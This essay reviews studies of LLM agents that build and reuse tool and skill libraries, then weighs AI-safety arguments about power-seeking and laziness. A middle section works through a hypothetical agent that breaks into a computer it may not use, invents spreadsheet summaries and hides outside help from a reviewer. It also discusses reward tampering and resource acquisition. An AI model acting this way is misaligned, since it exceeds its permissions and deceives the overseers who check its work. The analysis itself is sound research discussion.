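The other system, TroVE, answers questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, by having a model write fifteen Python programs for each one. Five don't use the library, five create a new helper function, and five use a function from the library. TroVE then picks the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This works because correct programs give the same answer while wrong ones tend to give different answers, so the right answer can win even if only six of the fifteen programs produce it.

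TroVE's developers had not released their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again and came within two percentage points of the published accuracy. The finished libraries held 15 functions in total, all of them in three of the seven subjects. Two of those functions contributed to later correct solutions. One checks whether a number is a perfect square, and it helped once. The other checks whether a number is prime, and it helped twice. That makes three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. (The count leaves out import statements such as `import math`, which a model can easily write from memory.)

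They then replaced the five attempts that used the library with five that did not, so TroVE still had fifteen votes. Eight programs now ignored the library and seven created a helper function. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and two of those increases were statistically significant. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. In geometry it fell slightly, although the geometry library contained only import statements.

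The test is fair because it keeps the number of attempts at fifteen. If the researchers had only deleted the library attempts, TroVE would have had ten votes instead of fifteen, and any gain from the other five would have been credited to the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues describe the original comparisons for both systems as sensible but, in hindsight, "too aggressive", because those comparisons removed too much at once.

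TroVE's developers fixed its schedule so that it tries to create a function for every question, whether or not anything suggests that a similar question will follow. Most of its library goes unused, which shows that a schedule set by developers can produce unneeded tools, but doesn't show how well a model would judge which tools to make.

### An equal budget for the baseline

In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si re-examined LEGO-Prover with newer models and searched more thoroughly for reuse. LEGO-Prover's developers had said that many lemmas were useful as examples even where the prover couldn't apply them directly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this soft reuse, which is similar to starting a programming project from an edited copy of an old one.

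To measure how closely a proof matched a lemma, they calculated the share of the lemma's words they would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear in the proof in the same order. Extra words in the proof didn't count. A 20-word lemma that needs five changes scores 0.25, and a lemma that the proof contains in full scores zero. They compared lemmas the prover had read with others LEGO-Prover had written for the same set of problems but never shown to the prover. If the prover borrows from what it reads, its proofs should look more like the lemmas it read than the ones it didn't.

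LEGO-Prover did use lemmas from its prompt in individual proofs. With GPT-4o mini, a lemma from the prompt appeared word for word in 13 of 189 successful proofs, and by name in 47. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that lemmas the prover had read were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas it had never seen. No model copied the same lemma exactly into two proofs. The only lemma name that appeared in more than one proof came from a faulty step, which LEGO-Prover's proof-correction rules then replaced. The lemmas were too specific to be useful again. Retrieval also limited reuse, because for some problems the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem.

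LEGO-Prover's better scores still needed an explanation. The baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has the model turn an ordinary proof directly into a formal one and try again if the checker rejects it. Earlier comparisons had given both systems the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt uses far more computing because the prover first breaks the problem down and the evolver runs in the background throughout. Using price as a stand-in for computing, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that one LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with the two GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. With GPT-4o mini, 100 baseline attempts cost as much as 17 LEGO-Prover attempts.

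| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The library appears to help the two stronger models when both methods get the same number of attempts, but the advantage disappears when they get the same budget. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also let the baseline keep trying until it had spent as much as LEGO-Prover. The baseline matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout with both GPT-4o models, but o3-mini cost more than twice what they had expected, and they couldn't afford to finish that run.

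The figures for o3-mini come from only about 24 problems, so one problem changes a run's score by about four points. With GPT-4o mini, the replication of LEGO-Prover reached only 25.8%, although its developers had reported 45.5% with an older model. The baseline came close to its published score. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts caused the shortfall and found no evidence that it did. One could fairly object that their largest experiment studied a system that was working badly. That objection doesn't apply to the 2024 count, which came from the developers' own logs.

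The 2025 study weakens claims about saved effort more than the other study does, because it measured how much computing the library used as well as how seldom the prover reused it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no earlier study of libraries written by language models that had compared systems using equal amounts of computing. They suggest that extra computing may also explain the results of DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own actions. Its developers reported leading results on GAIA, a test for general assistants, but little direct reuse, and they allowed every system 20 steps regardless of how much computing each step used. This explanation is a conjecture, since Berlot-Attwell and colleagues didn't rerun DynaSaur with equal computing.

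### Create and discard

LEGO-Prover and TroVE are unusual agents, and may not count as agents, and mathematics is an unusual subject. *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools* (Suppa and Kopčan, 2026), presented at the Conference on Language Modeling, tests whether the gains come from reuse in agents doing other kinds of work. In one condition, the agent creates a tool, uses it and keeps it for later tasks. In the other, it discards the tool after using it. Both conditions include any effect of writing a tool, such as having to think about the general form of a problem, so any difference between them should come from keeping the tools.

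The experiments used four models and two benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 programming tasks that use various Python libraries, and τ²-airline has 50 tasks in which the agent handles an airline customer's requests. Because a poor search method could make a good library look useless, the experiments included several ways of retrieving stored tools, including one that compares meanings and one that accounts for dependencies between tools.

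Across ten comparisons of keeping with discarding, the median effect of keeping was a gain of 0.4 percentage points and the mean was a loss of 0.4. Individual results ranged from 9.5 points worse to 6.0 points better. Suppa and Kopčan found no significant difference in any of the comparisons for which they report a paired significance test. On BigCodeBench-Hard, all eight conditions scored within two points of one another.

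With only 50 tasks, the airline benchmark can't support a very precise conclusion. Each task is worth two points, and if an agent succeeds about half the time, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about seven points. A single comparison could easily miss a real benefit of three or four points. Ten comparisons centred on zero are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than ten separate experiments, because they share tasks. A large benefit on these benchmarks looks unlikely.

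On the airline tasks, an agent that created tools and then discarded them scored 18 points higher than one that answered directly, so the gain did not come from keeping tools. The tool-making agent also ran in a different harness and had instructions about using tools, so Suppa and Kopčan added these differences in stages to measure the effect of each. Moving the direct agent into the same harness added 10 points, and a simple instruction to use its tools added another 6. The procedure for creating tools added only 2 points, equivalent to one task.

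The exact split of the 18 points is uncertain, because a different order could divide them differently if the pieces affect one another. But an experimenter who compared only the first and last agents would have credited tool creation with the whole gain. Suppa and Kopčan conclude that creating tools mostly gets an agent to use capabilities it already has. They recommend that studies of tool creation include a create-and-discard condition and run the baseline inside the same harness. Of the systems in the previous section, only SkillCraft had anything like a create-and-discard condition, in its single-use scripts.

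The 6-point gain came from one sentence of instruction. If an agent does better because someone told it to use the tools it had, the improvement isn't evidence that the agent judged for itself whether a tool was worth using.

### Skills written before the task

*SkillsBench* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, tests skills in Anthropic's format. The first version listed 86 tasks, of which 84 were evaluated. The tasks came from fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and software engineering, and a script checked whether the agent had passed. Each agent worked with no skills, with skills that the benchmark's contributors had curated for the task, or with skills it had written itself.

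Curated skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points across seven combinations of model and harness. Self-generated skills lowered it by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that Li and colleagues tested them on. GPT-5.2 accounts for most of that fall, with a loss of 5.6 points, while the other four models ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of 1.4.

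The prompt told the agents to write down relevant procedures before they attempted the task, so this result does not show how well agents learn from their own work. Without a finished run, error messages or tested code to draw on, the agents could only write what the model already believed. Some of the results were very vague, such as advice to use pandas, a Python library for handling data, without saying which functions to call. An agent that compiles a skill from a completed run has much more information to use.

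In the current version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluate 87 tasks in eight domains with 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raise the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. This is close to the earlier gain of 16.2 points, but the two figures come from different tests. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the current set with an earlier 86-task snapshot and finds 79 tasks in common, though the instructions, skills or software for some of them have changed.

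Self-generated skills now do clear harm in all three combinations that Li and colleagues tried:

| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

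The newer procedure uses two separate sessions, and the skills are still written before any attempt at the task. In the first session, an agent reads the task and writes skills with the help of Anthropic's skill-creator, itself a skill, and is told not to solve the task directly. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with only those skills and none of the first agent's reasoning.

Li and colleagues examined the runs and found three causes for the drop. In some runs, the second agent never discovered the skills. In others, writing the skills displaced work on the task. Some skills were also wrong but stated confidently. Li and colleagues accept that all three problems contributed to the loss of eight to twelve points, so it cannot be attributed to bad advice alone.

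The gain from curated skills was also measured in favorable circumstances. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The 16.6-point gain therefore applies to good skills on tasks that suit them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under harder conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the curated skills, and when those skills were mixed with distractors from a collection of 34,000.

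Even at full value, the gain from curated skills isn't evidence for reuse, because the skills supplied expertise that the models lacked and that no agent had gained from its own earlier tasks. They helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics and operations research (9.7). Each self-generated skill served only the task it was written for. Although Codex and Gemini CLI used the same skills in all three trials of a task, giving those skills three chances to be useful, these were the two combinations that lost the most.

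Some of the gains from code also fit the idea that a skill supplies ability the model lacks. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that tools written by a model mainly help models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. For stronger models, the benefit was limited, inconsistent or negative. Tools written by people helped consistently. In the work of Cai and colleagues and in SkillWeaver, weaker models likewise gained from functions that stronger models had written. The improvement in accuracy comes from a stronger model having written the function, so it would appear the first time the weaker model called it.

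### How much repetition can explain

Supporters of skill libraries can reply that an agent can't reuse a tool if nothing comes up twice, a point Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raise themselves. After looking through the MATH questions, they suspect that the questions are too diverse for a library of functions, and that Python's standard libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. For example, common Python packages include a prime-number check like TroVE's. The researchers' counts show that two systems hardly ever reused tools on two sets of problems, but they leave open whether those systems could have done so on more repetitive work.

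SkillCraft's tasks are repetitive by design. Chen and colleagues report that agents there called each skill 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks, which have three items to process, and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard tasks, which have five. The agents therefore used their skills almost as often as the tasks allowed. LEGO-Prover had only one verbatim reuse from 1,233 lemmas. The models in SkillCraft were newer and were explicitly advised to create skills, so repetition isn't the only difference. But it is probably the main reason why reuse was constant in SkillCraft and almost absent in LEGO-Prover.

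Repetition explains much less of the disagreement about whether an agent should keep its tools. In SkillCraft's main test, all the repetition is within a single task, so one short script with a loop can fetch the details of all five drinks, and the agent can delete it afterwards. The single-use scripts did this with less than half the tokens that saved skills needed. SkillCraft agrees with Suppa and Kopčan on this point. Repetition within a task is a good reason to write code, but an agent has reason to keep the code only if the work will recur in a later task.

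The airline benchmark result is harder for supporters to explain away. All 50 tasks concern the same company's bookings and rules, so some of the work must recur, yet keeping tools made no detectable difference. The reason may be that the benchmark already provides functions for common operations, such as looking up a reservation, which would leave little for new tools to do. If so, the airline tasks are more like the MATH questions than they appear, but testing this would require measuring how much repeated work the supplied functions leave.

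There is also evidence that repetition between tasks isn't enough to make skills reusable. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that skills an agent drew from the record of a whole task transferred unreliably, even though different tasks often share subtasks. Transfer improved when the agent divided the task into subtasks and made one skill for each. In the spreadsheet example, a skill for "total the branch files, write the summary and email it to the regional manager" is little use for a job that only needs the totals, even though both jobs involve adding up the columns. LEGO-Prover's overly specific lemmas may have had the same problem.

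The same study found that skills written as text transferred better than skills written as code. Cai and colleagues had found the reverse. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo did far better with a Python function than with reasoning in words. However, their questions all had the same form, which suits a fixed procedure. When a new task is only similar to earlier ones, an agent can adapt written advice more easily than it can call a function whose inputs no longer fit. This would explain why the two results differ, though neither study tested it. It also suggests that code helps most when tasks keep the same form.

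Supporters can also object that a library might let an agent complete the same number of tasks with fewer tokens. Suppa and Kopčan's ten comparisons measure success rates, so a zero effect there doesn't rule out a saving. On 48 of SkillCraft's tasks, saved skills did cut token use, though they slightly lowered success. The objection is a good answer to Suppa and Kopčan but a weaker one to the 2025 study of LEGO-Prover, which fixed the budget and found no benefit from the library.

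Skill libraries don't always save effort either. Lin and colleagues found that Codex did better with skills it had created than with none, and finished much faster, but used more tokens than with no skills or with skills that people had written. Whether those skills saved effort depends on whether effort is measured in tokens or time. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of research on tools and skills, adds that a claim about effort should state whether it includes preparation and over how many future uses it spreads that preparation. Voyager's trials in new Minecraft worlds, for instance, left preparation out.

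Repeated work is common outside benchmarks. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in commercial use that rewrote code for the same procedural steps at every request. The company's written procedures already identified these steps, so the developers knew which tools would be needed again and had an agent turn the steps into tested tools before the system went into service. Median response time was 42% lower with the tools than when the agent wrote the code afresh each time. This is close to a comparison between keeping code for reuse and discarding it after each request.

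Repetition accounts for most of the gap in how often agents reuse their tools, but only part of the gap in how much they gain from keeping them. The rest is hard to explain because the studies that found little benefit mostly measured accuracy on varied tasks, while those that found a large benefit mostly measured tokens on repetitive tasks. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the measure, an experimenter could vary how many later tasks share a step, run versions of one agent that keep or discard their tools in the same harness, and count every token, including those spent making and finding tools. If repetition is the explanation, the version that discards tools should use fewer tokens when few tasks share the step, and the version that keeps them should use fewer when many do. SkillCraft's test of transfer between easy and hard tasks comes closest to this experiment, but it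 left out the tokens spent making the skills and had no version that discarded them.

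## Two arguments about what an effort-saving agent would acquire

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether an agent that dislikes effort would stop at writing a small script or go on to acquire computers and other resources to do its work. "Dislikes" here means only that the agent chooses the option that takes less effort when other things are equal. These writers mostly have in mind future systems far more capable than today's agents.

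### Laziness as a limit on ambition

*Laziness in AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, starts from a common worry. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money and contacts, so an AI with almost any goal would want them. Most people could use these too, yet few spend sixty years gathering them. The post attributes this to complacency and fear of hard work, and proposes giving AI systems the same trait by penalising hard work, "especially hard work right now".

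In the suggested scheme, half of everything the AI values depends on staying under a limit on work in the next hour, a quarter depends on the hour after that, an eighth on the third hour, and so on. The first hour counts for as much as all later hours together, so an agent that broke the limit now to guarantee easy hours later would lose as much as it could gain. The same is true at every later hour, so the agent would never gain overall by working hard now to avoid hard work later, whether the work was a takeover or writing a useful script. It could still do either one slowly, staying under the limit each hour. The shares also add up to everything the AI values, so a designer would have to reduce them to give the task itself any value.

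One commenter suggested measuring effort by the energy needed to reach each goal. An AI that wanted to see smiling faces would then speak kindly to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles, because the wiring takes far more energy. Another commenter objected that a lazy AI couldn't do anything very complex, and that small chances of harm add up. If a bomb takes ten steps, and each action has a one in a thousand chance of being the next step, the AI would finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average. The second objection applies better to an AI that chooses somewhat randomly among acceptable actions than to one that consistently avoids work, since the latter could skip the ten steps.

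The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes a related, joking tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who claims that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than tampering with its own reward. Bach was answering a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that values only paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. In Bach's view, the AI would find it easier to alter itself to stop caring about paperclips.

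Tomasik (2014) gives a reason to doubt this, though he calls the argument speculative. An agent clever enough to fake its reward may also see that doing so would defeat its current goals. A machine that wants paperclips would see no value in faking its reward, because that would produce no paperclips. Bach's remark applies more naturally to an AI that values the reward signal itself, but even that AI might want resources to stop people from changing the signal back.

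Commercial pressure could also make AI systems lazy. Companies pay for computing and customers dislike waiting, so developers have a reason to keep whichever model gets acceptable-looking results with the least computation. A model selected this way might cut corners and mislead people about it. But taking over the world would require enormous work and carry a high risk of failure, so such a model would have little reason to try.

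### Laziness as a reason to acquire

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject laziness as a safeguard in two online supplements to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a person who hates doing any more work than necessary and sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant. Making the servant takes some effort, but the servant would then do all the work "forever after". The servant doesn't share the person's dislike of work, so the person's laziness doesn't limit what the servant does.

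Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. Someone without grand ambitions might still ask a genie to wipe out malaria if it took only a wish. As an agent becomes more capable, it can achieve more with the same effort, so the same amount of laziness rules out less.

They expect that training an AI to behave lazily would produce only "a surface patch", which would fail once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. They think a planner built to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one built to push only a little and never to build anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. Their prediction is about superintelligence, so tests on current agents can support it only indirectly.

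Steve Omohundro had earlier made a more general case for acquisition in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates both with a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want a more efficient search algorithm, because it would spend the effort on an improvement once and benefit for the rest of its life. This is the break-even rule with a very large number of reuses.

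However, Omohundro derives both acquisition and efficiency from the robot's goal of winning, rather than deriving acquisition from efficiency. The robot plays better if it has more computing power and if it wastes less. An agent could likewise write tools and gather resources because both help it reach its goal, without minding effort at all. So even if Omohundro is right, tool-writing doesn't have to be an early stage of a process that leads to theft.

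Omohundro's reasoning also conflicts with one of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they write that a lazy AI wouldn't mind modifying itself to "cure" its laziness if that were easy. His chess robot would resist a programmer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued low effort would resist becoming hard-working. It could still build a hard-working helper, so this objection doesn't affect the servant example.

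### One dislike of effort, three results

The argument that a lazy agent would acquire resources needs three premises:

1. The agent counts the effort it will face later as well as the effort it faces now.
2. Acquiring a resource takes less effort than the resource saves.
3. The agent can't save even more by doing less of the job.

The spreadsheet example shows how much depends on them. Each spreadsheet took 6,000 tokens by hand, or 1,000 with a script that took 42,000 to write. Suppose the agent could also gain access to a second agent, on a computer it has no permission to use, and hand over the whole job at 100 tokens per spreadsheet. Gaining access takes 20,000 tokens of effort if a password is in one of the files, 300,000 if the agent has to search for a way in, and 3 million if it has to get past good security. The agent counts only its own effort and chooses the option with the lowest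 total.

| Spreadsheets the agent plans for | By hand | Script | Second agent, easy access | Second agent, moderate access | Second agent, hard access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18,000 | 45,000 | 20,300 | 300,300 | 3,000,300 |
| 50 | 300,000 | 92,000 | 25,000 | 305,000 | 3,005,000 |
| 600 (one year) | 3,600,000 | 642,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 | 3,060,000 |

The agent's dislike of effort stays the same, but what it acquires depends on how much work it has and how hard it is to get access to the second agent. For three spreadsheets, it works by hand and acquires nothing, even if access is easy. For fifty, it writes a script unless access is easy. Over a year, it acquires the second agent even if access is moderately hard, but keeps to the script if access is very hard.

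### Whether later effort counts

With moderate access, the second agent starts to take less total effort than the script at 287 spreadsheets. An agent that minimizes effort only over the current batch of fifty will never reach that point. The servant who works "forever after" appeals to the lazy person because that person is planning far ahead.

An agent might also give later effort some weight, but less than present effort. If each month's work counts half as much as the previous month's, an endless series of monthly batches counts as 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which never exceeds 100 spreadsheets. The script is still worthwhile, but the moderately hard break-in is not. With these numbers, any discount of at least 18% a month rules out the break-in. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggested giving an AI a strong preference for the near future, so that it couldn't plot for long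 and any betrayal would come too early to succeed.

Discounting future savings of effort does not stop an agent from using a password left in a file. Using the password saves effort overall from the fourth spreadsheet, while writing the script does so only from the ninth, so an agent that looks far enough ahead to write the script also looks far enough ahead to use the password.

The agent's objective must also include the effort of later runs. An agent that minimises only the tokens in its current run has no reason to save the script, let alone acquire a second agent for later runs.

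### The full cost of acquiring

The effort of acquiring something includes the effort of keeping it. Suppose there is an even chance that an administrator notices the moderate break-in and closes the account at once. If the agent can simply try again, it needs two attempts on average, and its yearly token use rises from 360,000 to 660,000, slightly more than the script's 642,000. Better security and penalties for misuse can therefore limit what a lazy agent acquires, even if it plans far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's genie illustrates the weakness of relying on these measures, because a more capable agent would find the same break-in easier.

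It also matters whose effort the agent counts. The table leaves out the second agent's tokens. If the first agent counted those too, each spreadsheet would still take 6,000 tokens, plus 100 to hand it over, so delegation would never save tokens. The energy measure suggested on LessWrong would include the second agent's work if the first agent predicted it correctly, whereas the lazy person with a servant counts only their own work. A dislike of all effort spent on the goal would limit what an agent acquires much more strongly, although such an agent might still acquire a faster chip or a better algorithm that reduced the total.

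### Doing less of the job

An agent could also open a few of the spreadsheets and make up the other summaries. If an invented summary takes 100 tokens, inventing one takes no more effort than passing the file to a second agent, and it requires no setup. Making up summaries is then the option that takes the least effort for any number of spreadsheets. This is a more ordinary version of Bach's point that faking success may be easier for an AI than achieving it.

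If a reviewer catches half of the invented summaries and makes the agent redo them by hand, each one takes 3,100 tokens on average. From the twenty-first spreadsheet on, the script takes fewer tokens than cheating. Over a year, cheating takes 1.86 million tokens, far more than either the script or the moderately hard break-in. So a check that stops an agent from cutting corners also gives it more reason to write tools and more to gain from unauthorised help. A reviewer who looks only at the finished summaries wouldn't notice that help, since the second agent's work may be good.

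### What the general case for power-seeking establishes

The calculation so far leaves out everything an agent might care about besides effort. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar complaint about the wider case for AI catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as money or computing power. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Neither is enough for the argument for catastrophe, which requires that many agents would pursue power to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the leading defences don't establish this stronger claim.

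Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent could likewise identify someone else's computer as a way to save work and still leave it alone.

The main formal result Thorstad criticizes is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They took an agent's possible future states, shuffled the rewards among them in every possible way, and asked which first move was best under most shuffles. It tends to be a move that keeps more options open. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state permanently, so avoiding it is best under most shuffles. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

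Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep in various ways. The theorem then implies that most shuffles favour going there. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, the number of options doesn't predict what they will do. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that training doesn't assign those values by shuffling. This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from a count of options, but it doesn't show that training will produce the right values.

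He also asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it said no. The answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but is little evidence of what the model would do as an agent halfway through a long job, with a less harmful shortcut available.

Thorstad's objection is also to claims about catastrophe. He accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, so an agent that borrowed another department's computer would not contradict his view.

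Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence. He models an agent choosing between positions, each of which lets it bring about a range of outcomes with various probabilities. He treats the agent's goals as random, to represent an observer who knows nothing about them. If one position offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If a position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, an agent with any goals is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

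Few real choices are so clear, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. Suppose there are ten, and one position lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes equally and hates the tenth is certain of a good result in the first position and has an 11 in 12 chance of one in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1 in 9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1 in 4 chance in the second. These two agents would choose different positions, so an observer has to know something about an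 agent's goals to predict its choice.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet life. He leaves preferences about an agent's own actions for later work, and a dislike of effort is most naturally a preference of that kind. He suggests that if an observer knows nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so power-seeking could still be more likely on balance. But if the observer has seen the agent avoid effort, the agent's time horizon and the effort of acquiring things are better guides to what it will acquire than a result about random goals.

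### What the arguments predict about tool-writing agents

If laziness limits ambition, agents should write the smallest tool that does the job, leave spare budget unused, and turn down extra capacity that takes work to set up. They should also attempt less when the penalty on effort is heavier.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, by contrast, an agent that looks far ahead should move from scripts to automation and rented machines, and then to whatever access it can get, as it expects more repeats. A heavier penalty on effort could push it further. In the yearly example, moderate access saves 282,000 tokens compared with the script. If the agent's reluctance to break rules counts as much as 400,000 tokens of effort, it would keep to the script. If its designers doubled the weight it gives to effort, the same saving would count as 564,000 tokens against that 400,000, and it would break in.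 People who propose laziness as a safeguard therefore need to say whether they would make the agent care more about all effort or only about effort in the near future, because the first change can make it more acquisitive and the second makes it less so.

Thorstad's bank example suggests a third pattern, though he makes no prediction about agents that write tools. An agent with good enough values would use more of the capacity it was given as the work grew, but it would not exceed its permissions, no matter how much effort a break-in would save.

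All three views are consistent with an agent that writes a script to handle fifty spreadsheets. To distinguish between them, an experimenter would have to offer the agent a script, permitted extra capacity and forbidden access, then vary the expected number of repeats and the penalty on effort.

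## Whether a stored tool repays the cost of making it

In the spreadsheet example, which uses invented numbers, a script saves work overall from the ninth file on. Ni and colleagues, a group at NVIDIA, measured how much work it takes to make stored procedures and how much using them saves, for a system called SkillCache. They found that a procedure breaks even after between one and two reuses, which is surprisingly low, but the agent first has to do the task once the slow way. The number of reuses needed also rises when the procedure is compared with ways of remembering that take less work.

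### Compiling before the first run

SkillCache starts from a human-written skill. An agent with such a skill still has to read it, plan the work and issue each command itself, which took a median of 14 model calls per request in NVIDIA's tests. Much of this is mechanical, such as copying a value from one output into the next command. Compiling the skill turns the mechanical parts into programs, so the model doesn't have to work through them again.

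Ni and colleagues first tried writing programs before any agent had attempted the task. A compiler, itself a language-model agent, read the request and the skill and wrote programs for the steps that looked mechanical. Another agent then used those programs to do the task. The researchers ran the comparison on 84 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agent with the programs used 0.71 times as many tokens per task as an agent with only the skill. Including the compiler's tokens raised the ratio to 1.24, and the agent with the programs then used more tokens on 58 of the 84 tasks. This comparison counts all the compiler's tokens against a single use of the programs, so on many tasks later uses would make up the difference. On 30 tasks they never would, because the agent with the programs used more tokens than the agent with only the skill even without the compiler's tokens.

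The compiler had to guess what the tools would return and which branch of the skill the task would follow. On 32 tasks a program visibly failed, and recovering from the failure used up most of the saving. On ten others a program gave a wrong answer without an error message, and nine of those scored zero. SkillsBench's self-generated skills, which agents also wrote before attempting the task, had done badly too.

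### Compiling after one run

SkillCache waits until the agent has done a task once before making a tool for it. The idea comes from just-in-time compilers, which monitor a program as it runs and then generate faster code for the path it took.

1. **Record.** The agent handles the request in the usual way, and the harness saves every tool call with its inputs and its result or error.
2. **Compile.** The compiler reads the request, the skill and the record. It drops the failed attempts, keeps the code that worked and joins neighbouring mechanical steps into one program. Anything that depends on the request, such as a file path, becomes an input to fill in each time. Steps that need judgement stay as written instructions.
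3. **Replay.** The harness checks that the programs parse and fit together, then runs them in a fresh copy of the task's environment with the original inputs. It sends any failures back to the compiler, which gets three attempts. If none passes, the compiler writes the procedure out in words.
4. **Reuse.** When a later request arrives, the model decides whether the stored procedure applies. If it does, an ordinary program called the executor runs the compiled steps one after another. It returns to the model only for a missing input, a judgement or a step whose program has failed.

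One SkillsBench task is to simulate a cache from a request log and a settings file. On the later run, the model supplies three file paths, one program runs the simulation and writes the report, and a second program checks that the totals add up.

Ni and colleagues ran the whole process three times on all 87 tasks. These are the averages per task:

| | Sonnet 4.6, first run | Sonnet 4.6, reuse | Opus 4.8, first run | Opus 4.8, reuse |
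|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.31M | 0.25M | 1.06M | 0.27M |
| Cost | $0.90 | $0.17 | $1.21 | $0.30 |
| Model calls | 23.6 | 5.6 | 20.9 | 6.7 |
| Time | 372 s | 103 s | 373 s | 113 s |
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

Token use fell by 81% with Sonnet and 74% with Opus, while scores barely changed. The savings were larger when the compiler could turn more of a procedure into programs. Procedures made up entirely of programs used 89% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 87% fewer with Opus, compared with 56% and 48% fewer for procedures written out in words.

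Seeing a real run explains much of the improvement over compiling in advance, but probably not all of it. Replay also helps, and the programs written in advance never went through it because there were no observed inputs to replay them with. When replay led the compiler to change a procedure, the final version used 59% fewer tokens than the first draft with Sonnet and 36% fewer with Opus.

The later run in this test repeated the first request on the same files. A user who wanted the same result again could keep the first answer, so the test measures the most that a stored procedure could save.

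The averages also include tasks that the agent got wrong. SkillCache doesn't have access to the score, so it compiles failed runs as well as successful ones. Sonnet scored only 0.54 on average, so a good part of its saving came from reaching the same wrong answer with fewer tokens. A failed run can also produce a procedure that makes the next attempt longer. In one task, which was to build a model of Georgia's economy, the compiled program couldn't open the data file it had downloaded. The agent took over and made 104 model calls, compared with 53 the first time, and scored zero again.

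### The break-even count in dollars and in tokens

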